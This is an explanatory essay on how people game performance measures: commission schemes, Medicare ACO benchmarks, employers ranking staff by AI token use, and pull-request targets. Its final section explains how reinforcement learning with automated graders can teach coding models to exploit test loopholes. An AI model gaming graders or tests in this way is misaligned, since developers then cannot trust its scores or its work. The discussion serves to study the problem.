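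A company might put up with this because it doesn't know it is happening. Deals signed at the end of a quarter look like the result of hard work, and managers cannot see what the customer would have paid a month later. But a company could also know and reasonably do nothing, because the 6% to 8% is the cost of only one side effect of the scheme. If the accelerating commission leads people to sell 10% more than a flat one would, and mispricing then takes 7% of the revenue, the company still ends up about 2% ahead before paying commissions. A flat rate would remove the reason to shift deals between quarters, but it might also drive the best salespeople to a rival that pays more for large sales.

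The job-training programme suggests further reasons for leaving a gamed measure in place. The alternative can be very expensive, like the $21 million study, and its results may arrive too late for managers to use. Revising a measure can also do harm, as removing the cost measure may have done. And in the earlier effort-and-gaming model, a scheme can be worth keeping if the useful work it produces is worth more than the waste from gaming.

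The people who revise the terms may also have a stake in the result. In *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2015) studied sales managers who had their own sales quotas and some power over their subordinates' quotas and jobs. He estimates that 13% to 15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers reflect the managers' own quotas.

A manager can benefit from keeping a weak salesperson even when it is bad for the firm. If her team is $40,000 short of its quota and he is likely to bring in $50,000 before the deadline, dismissing him now could cost her a bonus. A replacement might sell twice as much over the next year, but would spend the first weeks learning the job. Most of the decisions Benson studied had other explanations. Even so, the managers a firm relies on to correct a bad quota have quotas of their own to meet.

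## Medicare provider groups paid to beat a cost target that is reset

The job-training centres had little reason to hold back, because their standards were based on results from centres across the country, and one centre's good year barely changed those standards. Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays doctors and hospitals to beat a cost target based largely on their own past spending. These providers can inflate their savings, but they may also lose by saving too much.

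Medicare traditionally pays a fee for each service, so a doctor who keeps a patient out of hospital saves Medicare thousands of dollars and receives none of the savings. Congress created the Medicare Shared Savings Program in 2010 to change this. Doctors, hospitals and other providers can form an accountable care organization (ACO). The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains in *Shared Savings Program* that an ACO may receive part of what it saves. At the start of 2026, 511 ACOs had 12.6 million patients, according to CMS's *2026 Shared Savings Program Fast Facts* (2026).

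CMS assigns each patient to the ACO whose clinicians provide the largest share of her primary care, though she can still see any doctor. The clinicians bill Medicare as before. After each year ends, CMS adds up what it paid for the ACO's patients, including for care outside the ACO, and compares the total with a benchmark. CMS bases the benchmark on spending in the three years before the contract, then updates it for rising costs and changes in the patients' health. An ACO whose total is far enough below the benchmark receives a share of the difference if it also meets a quality standard. About three quarters of ACOs have "two-sided" contracts that also require them to repay part of any overspending.

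LaPointe (2026) reported in *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* that recorded savings reached $7.4 billion in 2025, the most so far. Medicare kept $2.5 billion. The ACOs received the other $4.9 billion, and 80% of them earned a payment, according to *Medicare Shared Savings Program saved more than $2.5 billion in 2025* (The Priority Review, 2026), a machine-written summary of the agency's announcement. These savings are the difference between a benchmark and actual spending, and nobody can observe what the same patients would have cost without the programme.

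### One saving over two contracts

A hypothetical ACO has 10,000 patients who cost Medicare $12,000 each a year, and prices and the patients' health stay the same. The ACO hires nurses to phone patients after they leave hospital, and spending per patient falls by 5% to $11,400. This saves Medicare $6 million a year, and the ACO receives half. The nurses cost $2 million a year, so the ACO gains $1 million a year.

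Five years later the ACO signs a second contract. CMS sets the new benchmark from the last three years of the first one, when each patient cost $11,400. The nurses keep phoning patients and spending stays at $11,400, so the ACO earns nothing. Medicare now keeps all $6 million in savings each year, while the ACO still pays $2 million a year for the nurses. To earn $3 million again, it would have to cut spending to $10,800 per patient. The ACO gains $5 million over the first contract and loses $10 million over the second, so an ACO that foresaw this would have had no financial reason to hire the nurses.

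The ACO could dismiss the nurses when the second contract begins. Spending would then return to $12,000, putting the total $6 million a year above the new benchmark. If the ACO had to repay half of that excess, it would owe $3 million a year and would do better to keep the nurses. But the programme is voluntary, so the ACO can leave, dismiss the nurses and owe nothing.

ACOs could also gain by spending more in the last year before a contract. Douven, McGuire and McWilliams (2015), in *Avoiding Unintended Incentives in ACO Payment Models*, pointed out that the original rules gave that year a weight of 60% in the benchmark. An extra dollar of spending in that year added 60 cents to the benchmark in each of the next three years, or $1.80 in all, and an ACO with a half share of savings could collect up to 90 cents of it. If the year was also the last of an earlier contract, the extra dollar cost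 the ACO 50 cents in lost bonus, leaving a net gain of up to 40 cents plus the fee for the service.

### Beating the benchmark without saving money

Sicker people cost more, so CMS adjusts the benchmark by a risk score that depends partly on the diagnoses clinicians have recorded. If more thorough recording raises the average score in the example by 3%, the first benchmark rises from $12,000 to $12,360, and the ACO receives an extra $1.8 million a year although nobody's care has changed. The new diagnoses may be accurate, because a doctor whose fee doesn't depend on a patient's old heart condition may never have recorded it. CMS can't easily tell more complete records from ones with exaggerated diagnoses.

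Under the original rules, new diagnoses could not raise the benchmark while a patient stayed with the ACO, though a lower score could reduce it. In *Risk Adjustment In Medicare ACO Program Deters Coding Increases But May Lead ACOs To Drop High-Risk Beneficiaries*, Markovitz, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2019) found no consistent change in patients' scores when they came under the programme. But patients at the 95th percentile of risk had a 21.6% chance of leaving it, compared with 16.0% for those at the median. Because a patient who was getting sicker raised the ACO's spending but not its benchmark, the rule may have given ACOs a reason to let such patients go.

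An ACO can also lose expensive clinicians. CMS identifies the members of an ACO by the tax number under which they bill. Take a practice of four doctors with equal numbers of patients. Three have patients who cost $11,000 a year, the fourth has patients who cost $16,000, and the average is $12,250. If the fourth doctor moves to a practice outside the ACO and his patients follow him, spending drops to $11,000. The benchmark stays near $12,250, because the practice's history still includes his old patients, and the ACO records a saving of about 10%. If he had billed alone under his own tax number, CMS would have removed his history along with him, and there would have been no gain. (Risk adjustment takes back part of the gain when recorded illness explains why his patients cost so much.)

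If a doctor has two tax numbers, one inside the ACO and one outside, and bills a costly patient's visits through the outside number, CMS might not assign the patient to the ACO. CMS (2026) proposed in July to ignore those outside charges, to stop billing patterns from favouring an ACO in this way. The agency adopted the change for 2028, according to the National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026).

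An ACO can also earn a bonus by luck, because spending on a few thousand patients can change by several per cent from one year to the next by chance. In a one-sided contract, the ACO can collect in good years and owes nothing for overspending in bad ones. CMS filters out some of this luck by requiring a minimum saving, which is 3.9% for the smallest ACOs in one-sided contracts and 2% for the largest. Two-sided contracts work better, provided the ACO can't leave when it expects a loss.

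### Did ACOs get rid of expensive patients?

Two studies of the early years disagree about how much of the apparent saving was due to selection. *Performance in the Medicare Shared Savings Program After Accounting for Nonrandom Exit* (Markovitz and colleagues, 2019) used a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 2008 to 2014. It first compared ACO patients with other patients over time, adjusting for patient characteristics and local conditions, and the programme seemed to save $118 per patient per quarter.

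It also seemed to reduce hospital admissions for hip fracture by 0.24 per 1,000 patients per quarter. Markovitz and colleagues had chosen hip fractures as a check because an ACO can do little to prevent them in so short a time. The result suggests that ACO patients had become healthier than the comparison group in ways the data did not show.

Their second method used the share of nearby clinicians who had joined the programme. A patient can't change that share by switching between local doctors, so this kind of selection shouldn't affect the estimate. With this method, the estimated saving became a cost of $5 per quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of $51 to a cost of $62, and the effect on hip fractures disappeared. Clinicians at the 99th percentile of cost had a 30.4% chance of leaving the programme, compared with 13.8% for those in the middle.

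McWilliams, Hatfield and colleagues (2020), in *Savings or Selection?*, also used Medicare claims but followed them through 2015. Their main method removed any bias from ACOs leaving the programme or changing which practices and physicians their contracts covered, so an ACO could not look better in the analysis by dropping an expensive doctor. Among ACOs that joined in 2012 and 2013, savings before bonuses grew to between $139 and $302 per patient a year by 2015. Those that joined in 2014 saved little. Other analyses, such as following the same patients throughout or using how common ACOs were in each area, gave somewhat different estimates in the same direction. The researchers also looked for signs that ACOs had changed their membership or billing to earn bonuses, and found none.

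The two studies disagree less in their findings than in their conclusions. The first estimate by Markovitz and colleagues is a saving of $472 a year. That is well above the range McWilliams and colleagues found, as one would expect if selection had inflated the estimate and the later method had removed most of the inflation. The second Markovitz estimate is imprecise. Its interval runs from a saving of $204 a year to a cost of $248, which includes the lower part of the McWilliams range. The Markovitz data also end a year earlier, and savings were still growing.

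Costly clinicians left more often, but this alone doesn't show that ACOs pushed them out. A clinician at the 99th percentile may have a few very ill patients, and might move or drop out of the records for reasons unrelated to the bonus. The McWilliams study is better evidence on whether the early ACOs saved money. It is much weaker evidence about the present, because CMS has since changed the benchmark in ways that make selection more profitable, as McWilliams and colleagues warned.

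### Regional benchmarks and returned savings

CMS started to soften rebasing in 2015. It gave the three base years equal weight at renewal and added part of an ACO's earlier savings back to its new benchmark. A year later it replaced the returned savings with a regional adjustment, which moves the benchmark towards average spending in the ACO's area. An ACO's past savings then lower its new benchmark by less, because the benchmark also depends on spending by other providers in the area.

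The weakness of this approach is that it pays ACOs that already spent little. Suppose a region spends an average of $12,000 per patient and an ACO has always spent $11,000. If the adjustment closes half of the gap, the benchmark is $11,500, and an ACO with a 75% share earns $375 per patient without changing its spending. The adjustment also gives ACOs a reason to recruit doctors whose patients cost less than the regional average.

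The agency's "Pathways to Success" rule of December 2018 addressed several of these problems. It lengthened contracts from three years to at least five, and applied the regional adjustment to first contracts but capped it at 5% of national average spending. It also allowed risk scores to raise the benchmark by up to 3% over a contract. Most new ACOs had only two years before they had to accept some liability for losses. An ACO that left after June would owe a proportionate share of that year's loss, but one that expects a bad year can still leave in the spring without owing a share.

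CMS later relented and let inexperienced ACOs go up to seven years without liability. TechTarget reports that CMS has since cut the limit to five years for contracts starting in 2027 or later.

CMS resumed returning savings in 2024. It takes the ACO's average saving over the base years and adds half of it to the new benchmark, unless the regional adjustment is larger. For contracts from 2027 it will add 75%, to give more relief from what it calls the "ratchet effect". The table applies these rules to the ACO with the nurses, ignoring the regional adjustment and keeping the ACO's share of savings at half. The last column shows how much the ACO gets back in the second contract for one extra dollar spent in a base year. That dollar costs it 50 cents in lost bonus at the time.

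| Earlier saving returned to the benchmark | New benchmark | Paid to the ACO each year | Kept by Medicare each year | Later return on an extra $1 of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full rebasing) | $11,400 | $0 | $6 million | 83 cents |
| 50% | $11,700 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | 42 cents |
| 75% | $11,850 | $2.25 million | $3.75 million | 21 cents |
| All (no rebasing) | $12,000 | $3 million | $3 million | 0 cents |

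Under full rebasing, the ACO does better by wasting a dollar in a base year than by saving one. Returning half of the savings narrowly reverses this. The ACO recovers the nurses' $2 million cost only in the last two rows, so moving from 50% to 75% could determine whether it keeps them.

CMS is also limiting its regional adjustment. It found that ACOs in the ENHANCED track, which keep up to 75% of savings, recorded larger gross savings than those on the top level of the BASIC track, which kept 50%, but that the BASIC ACOs saved Medicare more after bonuses. The ENHANCED ACOs had much larger regional adjustments on average, and CMS concluded that some might be choosing the track for this advantage and not because they could cut costs. From 2027, CMS will cap the regional weight at 35% instead of 50% for low-spending ENHANCED ACOs in their second or later contract, and will let ACOs on the top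 BASIC level keep 60% of savings. The cheap ACO in the example would then receive $262.50 per patient for changing nothing, instead of $375.

### Rewriting the account after the year is over

Savings by other ACOs can slow the growth of an ACO's benchmark, even if that benchmark is never reset. CMS updates benchmarks partly by actual growth in regional and national spending, which slows when many ACOs save money. Since 2024, one third of the update for new contracts has come from a growth rate that CMS projects in advance, which ACO savings can't lower.

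Forecasts can be wrong, so in its 2027 rule CMS limited how far the projected rate can differ from national growth. The rate can be at most 1 percentage point below national growth or 1.5 points above it. If CMS forecast 4% and spending grew by 7%, it would now use 6%. Because the projected rate has a weight of one third, this adds about two thirds of a percentage point to the benchmark, or $80 on $12,000.

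CMS applied the lower limit retroactively to 2025 for ACOs that had started in 2024 or later, and delayed that year's accounts until November 2026 to do so. The limit presumably made enough difference to justify the delay, so part of the record saving for 2025 may come from a benchmark that CMS raised afterwards rather than from lower spending.

CMS also corrected for fraud by outsiders. In 2023, Medicare received a surge of suspicious bills for urinary catheters, many for patients who had never asked for any. ACOs had nothing to do with most of these bills, but the spending counted against them. CMS removed the suspect catheter codes from the 2023 accounts and from benchmarks that use 2023 as a base year. Otherwise the fraud would have reduced ACOs' bonuses and then inflated their next benchmarks. CMS has since adopted a general policy for billing that it judges significant, anomalous and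 highly suspect.

Neither of these late revisions penalized an ACO for doing well, though the second leaves CMS broad discretion over what counts as anomalous.

### What rebasing costs and what it protects

Rebasing makes sense when an ACO saves money by switching once to a cheaper supplier. The saving then takes no further effort, so taxpayers have little reason to keep paying a bonus for it every year. But the nurses save money only as long as somebody pays them, and the benchmark formula treats both kinds of saving alike.

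In this example, full rebasing leaves Medicare with $6 million a year if the ACO carries on for no reward and nothing if it gives up. If CMS returns 75% of the savings, the ACO has reason to carry on, and Medicare keeps $3.75 million. By this rough estimate, full rebasing saves Medicare more only if more than 62.5% of such ACOs would carry on unpaid. Some would, out of professional pride or because the nurses also help with patients who have other insurance.

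It is hard to say how much saving rebasing has prevented. A 2024 Congressional Budget Office review of Medicare ACOs attributed their small savings partly to weak incentives to reduce spending and to providers' freedom to enter and leave as it suited them. But the programme has recorded net savings for nine years in a row, which would be surprising if rebasing discouraged most effort to save.

But the record is weak evidence, because benchmarks became more generous over the same years. Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare ACOs saved $2.4B in 2024* (2025) reports gross savings of $643 per patient for 2024, more than twice the highest figure McWilliams and colleagues found for 2015. Some of the increase may reflect inflation and real improvement, and some probably reflects regional adjustments for ACOs whose spending was already low. ACOs do not seem to have saved money by making patients wait. They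 have done better than comparable physician groups on a survey measure of timely care every year since 2019, according to CMS's *Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Results* (2025).

On balance, full rebasing probably discouraged savings that require continued spending by the ACO, and CMS was right to move away from it. Returning savings is also risky, because CMS returns recorded savings whether they came from nurses' work, recorded diagnoses or a doctor's departure. Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026) reports that the agency expects its 2027 changes to bring in up to a million more patients and raise payments to ACOs by about $1.1 billion a year. Taxpayers gain only if real savings rise by more than that. If they don't, the higher payments could use up a large part of Medicare's own share of savings, which was $2.5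 billion in 2025.

### Ten years without rebasing

The Long-term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) model, a separate voluntary scheme, is due to run from January 2027 to the end of 2036. In its *LEAD Model Overview*, CMS promises ten years "without rebasing". ACOs can choose to receive up to 60% of savings and bear up to 50% of losses, or up to 100% of both. An ACO with the full share and the same nurses would save $6 million a year against an unchanged benchmark and keep nearly all of it for ten years, before CMS deducts a discount.

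CMS promises only "no traditional rebasing" in its *LEAD Model Frequently Asked Questions*, which also says that benchmarks should move over time towards a standard regional rate. That shift would not punish an ACO for its own savings as rebasing does, but it could still lower the benchmark of an ACO with a costly history. According to CMS's *Long-Term Enhanced ACO Design (LEAD) Model Payment Factsheet*, only a third of the yearly update comes from a projected rate, so savings by many ACOs together can still slow the growth of everyone's benchmark. In its *LEAD Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper* (2026), CMS also reserves the right to update the methods. The paper fixes the 4% cap on risk-score growth for the most seriously ill patients for only the first two years.

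ACOs have some reason to be wary, because LEAD comes from the CMS Innovation Center, which by law must change or end a model that it does not expect to save money or improve care. In 2022 the centre announced that it would redesign and rename LEAD's predecessor partway through its term.

A long commitment to one benchmark also makes a high starting point worth more to an ACO. LEAD bases its benchmark on spending in the three years before the model begins, including 2026. If 2026 had a weight of one third, an extra dollar of spending that year would add $3.33 to an ACO's benchmarks over the ten years, before any other adjustment. CMS first released the method on 15 July 2026, when more than five months of that base year remained. ACOs that spend less than their region would lose part of this gain, because higher spending shrinks their regional adjustment.

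LEAD makes it harder for an ACO to leave and return as a beginner. An ACO counts as new only if its legal entity has never taken part in a Medicare ACO programme, and if fewer than 40% of its practices and fewer than half of its clinicians have done so in the past five years. Setting benchmarks after 2036 is a harder problem. If ACOs expect a successor programme to base new benchmarks on their last three years of spending, they will again have a reason to save less from 2034 onwards.

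## Employees ranked by how much AI they use

Medicare rewards provider groups for spending less. In 2025 and 2026, by contrast, several technology companies ranked employees by how much they used AI, an expensive resource, with the heaviest users at the top.

The resource was tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, so a question of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). An AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps on its own, can use millions of tokens.

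Employers that had bought AI tools wanted to know whether anyone used them. Token counts were easy to collect, while the value of a programmer's work is hard to measure. Many programmers were also reluctant to use the tools. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites a survey by DORA, a research programme on software teams, in which about 30% of developers put little or no trust in AI output. In 2025, the online-shop company Shopify built the first token ranking known to Gergely, who writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. By the spring of 2026, people called running up one's token count on purpose "tokenmaxxing".

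### Meta's leaderboard and Meta's reviews

A Meta employee independently built the best-known ranking and called it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 staff, displayed the top 250, and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days, staff used more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per person. The top user used 281 billion. If that was also a 30-day total, it averages about 108,000 tokens a second, day and night, so AI agents must have accounted for nearly all of it.

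Munis calculates that this one user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. At the same price, the whole company's usage would cost $300 million. Gergely estimates $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, but thinks discounts could bring the bill down to somewhere above $100 million.

Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. A few Meta engineers told Gergely that people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that anyone could see this in their prompt logs. These accounts show that gaming happened, but not how much of the 60 trillion tokens was wasted.

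The news site The Information reported on the leaderboard in early April 2026, and it was gone two days later. According to a notice in its place, it was removed because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee took it down "at their discretion", without being asked by the company. Gergely, however, wrote that Meta had abolished it, perhaps after realising how much waste it caused. Neither the notice nor Meta's statement mentions waste, so the closure is poor evidence that Meta corrected a measure because people had gamed it.

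Claudeonomics offered only titles and attention, and was separate from Meta's formal reviews. In 2025 the head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company introduced a review system with larger bonuses for the highest performers. It also had an official token dashboard for software engineers. An employee who must show impact and knows that the company can see token counts has reason to worry about a low count, even though token use is not the same as impact.

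Twenty-six employees whom Meta was about to lay off sued the company in July 2026. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports the employees' claim that Meta used token dashboards, keystroke monitoring and algorithmically assisted rankings, among other things, to choose the 8,000 people it was dismissing. All 26 had taken medical, parental or family leave, during which an employee uses no tokens. The legal website FindLaw reports a further claim that a review system called Checkpoint used AI adoption as its main measure and that people's scores dropped after an absence.

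Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Those people could still have taken token counts into account. The claims remain allegations, and these reports do not link Claudeonomics to the layoffs.

### Amazon's assurance and its reversal

Amazon had a formal target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Early in 2026 it also began tracking token consumption on internal rankings. In May the Financial Times reported that staff were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for creating AI agents, to climb these rankings. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* relays the report.

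The weekly target gave developers no reason to run up their AI use, because a developer who asked an AI model one question on Monday already counted in full and further questions added nothing. A ranking by tokens has no such limit, because developers can keep using more tokens to overtake each other.

Amazon told employees that the token figures did not count in performance reviews, but some did not believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times. Even a sincere assurance is hard to believe, because a manager who has seen the ranking may be influenced by it unintentionally, and an employee can't check what went into her rating. Very little doubt is enough to make gaming worthwhile. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that a low count will cost her a $10,000 bonus, a higher count is worth $100 to her, and setting an AI agent to work on something useless takes a few minutes.

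The same month, Amazon discontinued KiroRank, a ranking that employees had created. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked employees not to use AI just for the sake of using it, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

On 27 October Amazon published a memo that had gone to its software engineers in September. The memo called token consumption, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" when they are disconnected from results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. It warned that turning them into targets encourages waste and makes software more complicated. If an engineer's work does not benefit from current AI tools, the memo said, that is "a finding, not a failing". It said managers should compare the teams that use AI most and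 least to see whether heavier use goes with better delivery. Amazon has not capped anyone's tokens. One of its vice presidents said that it looks at product launches and successful changes to live systems, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*.

But the memo also told engineers that it was "appropriate" to use the same figures, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*. A columnist in Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) complained that Amazon had declared the measure broken and then explained why it would keep using it. This is a little unfair, because a token count can be informative as long as nobody is rewarded for it, much as the job-training centres' employment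 rate may have been before awards depended on it. Still, an employee who doubted the assurance in May will find support for her doubts in October.

### Staying off the bottom of the list

Microsoft had kept a similar leaderboard since January 2026. An engineer there told Gergely that he didn't want to reach the top but was afraid of looking like someone who "uses too little AI". He asked an AI model questions the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features he never intended to finish, and used it for jobs he could do faster by hand. This is one anonymous account, so it shows how and why someone might inflate a count but not how common this was.

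Microsoft later changed course as well. Infobae reports that since July each division has had a token budget, employees have been able to see what they spend, and the default model has been cheaper. According to a memo published by the news site 404 Media, the head of Microsoft's AI division told staff in August that the company was not trying to maximise token use.

At Salesforce, a program on each engineer's computer showed the minimum the company expected them to spend, which at one point was $170 a month across two coding tools. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average. If everyone spends 10% more than the previous month's average, the average triples in a year, even if nobody is trying to spend the most.

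Roy's machinists scolded fast workers because their output could bring a rate cut for everyone. Heavy token users also hurt their colleagues by making them look idle, but there are no reports that employees agreed to limit their use. Most of their rivals were strangers in other teams, and they could match the heavy users with almost no effort. Conaway has heard of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues. This is also withholding, though the aim was to hide a useful method from other employees, not from the employer.

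### A measure that costs the employer money

A trainee's employment or a month's beverage sales is at least a result, whereas tokens are an input that the employer pays for. If an AI agent left running overnight uses 100 million tokens at $5 per million, it takes a minute of the employee's evening and costs the company $500. In the earlier effort-and-gaming model, this means that k is close to zero and that the employer pays for each unit of gaming on top of any reward. The job-training programme's cost measure had many faults, but it did count spending against a centre.

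AI companies have made this worse by changing how they charge. The Indian Express notes that they have been moving from flat subscriptions to prices based on use. Under a flat subscription, a manager who wants people to experiment can reward any use, because even a pointless question adds nothing to the employer's bill. When the employer pays for each token, the same ranking rewards people for increasing that bill.

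Uber used up its 2026 budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by April, and its chief operating officer said in May that higher token use had not yet led to useful features for customers. Uber's forecast may have been too low, so overspending doesn't show that the tools failed to help. But companies could have turned against token rankings because of the expense, without learning anything about gaming. The Department of Labor rewrote its measures after it saw how centres responded to them, whereas an employer facing a bill several times larger than planned would want fewer tokens even if employees had used them all well.

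When a principal raises a target or cuts a rate, it still wants more of what it measures, but these companies went from wanting more tokens to wanting fewer within about six months. An engineer with a very high count seemed innovative in April and wasteful in September, perhaps for the same work. Tree planters who expected a better rate knew to slow down, but an employee who can't tell whether the next revision will favour high or low counts doesn't know whether to use more tokens or fewer. Her safest choice is probably to stay close to the average, as the Salesforce engineers were already doing.

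It is also unclear what the companies wanted to gain from their employees' token use. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all heavily invested in the technology they were urging on their staff. One Meta engineer suspected that the leaderboard's real purpose was to collect records of people using AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. That is a guess, and it fits badly with Meta's statement that an employee built the leaderboard independently. But if the engineer was right, extra usage would have partly served Meta's goal, and only the pointless tasks, which make poor training material, would clearly count as gaming.

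### The case for rewarding use

Most people who defend token rankings admit that employees can game them. Infobae reports that May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told the Wall Street Journal that some of the use was worthless and that this was fine. One of her employees had used almost 11 billion tokens, worth more than $50,000, in March. Habib is not a neutral judge, because Writer sells AI, but Gil Luria, an analyst who finds Amazon's rankings unhealthy, made a similar point, telling Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive.

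The argument for ranking is that it makes people try a tool they expect to be useless, which they otherwise wouldn't do and so would never find out whether they were right. If a ranking pushes 100 reluctant developers to waste $200 of tokens each per month for three months, it costs the company $60,000. If only ten of them discover a use worth $1,000 a month each, the company gets its money back in another six months.

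This justifies a temporary push and asking whether people use the tools at all, but not continuing to rank people by volume once everyone has tried them. An analyst quoted by SHRM, an association for personnel managers, similarly distinguishes adoption, meaning whether people are using AI, from tokens per quarter, which is a performance measure.

Shopify seems to have tracked employees' AI use without encouraging them to inflate it. Its head of engineering told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are building, which would embarrass anyone who was only inflating their usage. The company also renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. When someone's spending jumps within a day, it cuts off their access until they confirm that the jump was deliberate. Gergely thinks this worked well, but his evidence comes from the man who runs the system, and nobody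 has compared Shopify with a similar company that had no dashboard.

### Counting code instead of tokens

An employer can also count what people produce with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

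| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Size of the median pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month (from July 2025) | $42 | $856 |

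Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about flat. He and his colleagues also call the merge rate flat, though it fell by six points.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI tools with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Other methods give smaller or less certain effects. The rest of the doubling reflects changes that affected everyone at the company.

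A public target gives developers a reason to raise their pull request count without doing more work, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. Pull requests got larger, which suggests developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, which suggests they weren't padding the count with routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the target was announced, but rose as each developer started using AI and then used it more.

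The evidence on timing would help detect developers who gamed the target by hand, since they could have started in June 2025, but it is less useful for detecting those who gamed it with AI. AI makes useless code easier to write as well as useful code, so anyone who used it to inflate the count would also have started when they adopted it and done more with practice. He and colleagues acknowledge that a response to the target beginning exactly at adoption is the main alternative explanation. Size has become weaker evidence too, because an AI model can write 61 lines as easily as 35.

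The flat rate of reversals has a similar limit. Developers reverse a change that breaks something, but they have no reason to reverse a working feature that no customer wanted. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had handed much of the checking to AI tools. He and colleagues conclude that their checks are evidence against gaming but do not show what the added code was worth.

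The thinner human review doesn't show that anybody cheated either. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and people with twice as much to check will write fewer comments on each.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Commits, the changes that a developer saves, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive assistants, and by 180% with AI agents that work on their own. The 180% increase in commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reports. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps did not rise.

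A gap this wide between activity and results may look like gaming, but honest work can produce it. Before a release, people have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and AI has sped up these steps much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. To see what this implies, let A be coding done with AI, let H be the human work around it, and give them equal weight:

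output = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Output is 1 when A and H are both 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited coding would raise it by no more than 26%. If AI could fully replace the human work, the same increase in A would raise output by 90%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but developers who never gamed anything could show a gap much like the one Demirer and colleagues found.

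To find out whether rewards widened the gap, a researcher would need a test like Courty and Marschke's for the job-training centres. The researcher could check whether commits became a worse guide to releases after employers began rewarding commits, and whether the decline was smaller at companies that never rewarded them.

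## AI systems trained on graders that developers keep revising

A programmer with a pull-request target knows what the company counts and can decide whether to pad it. AI models that write code also learn from recorded results and pad them. A model isn't paid, but its score changes what it is likely to do next time, which affects both inflating and withholding.

### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task several times, and a grader scores each attempt. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of automated tests, sometimes with a second AI model as judge. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

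A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of 1 in the update, but if only one passes, it gets 3.9. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that on a hard task, a trick that the grader accepts is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so it changes the model a lot.

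Training can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't want a high score or know that a grader exists, just as a farmer who keeps seed from the heaviest plants gets heavier plants. Promising a model a reward, by contrast, may do little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models on 60 tasks, 240 runs in all, and found that mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. A policy that changed the resources allocated to each task raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. An experiment of this size could miss a small effect of wording, and it measured task success, not cheating.

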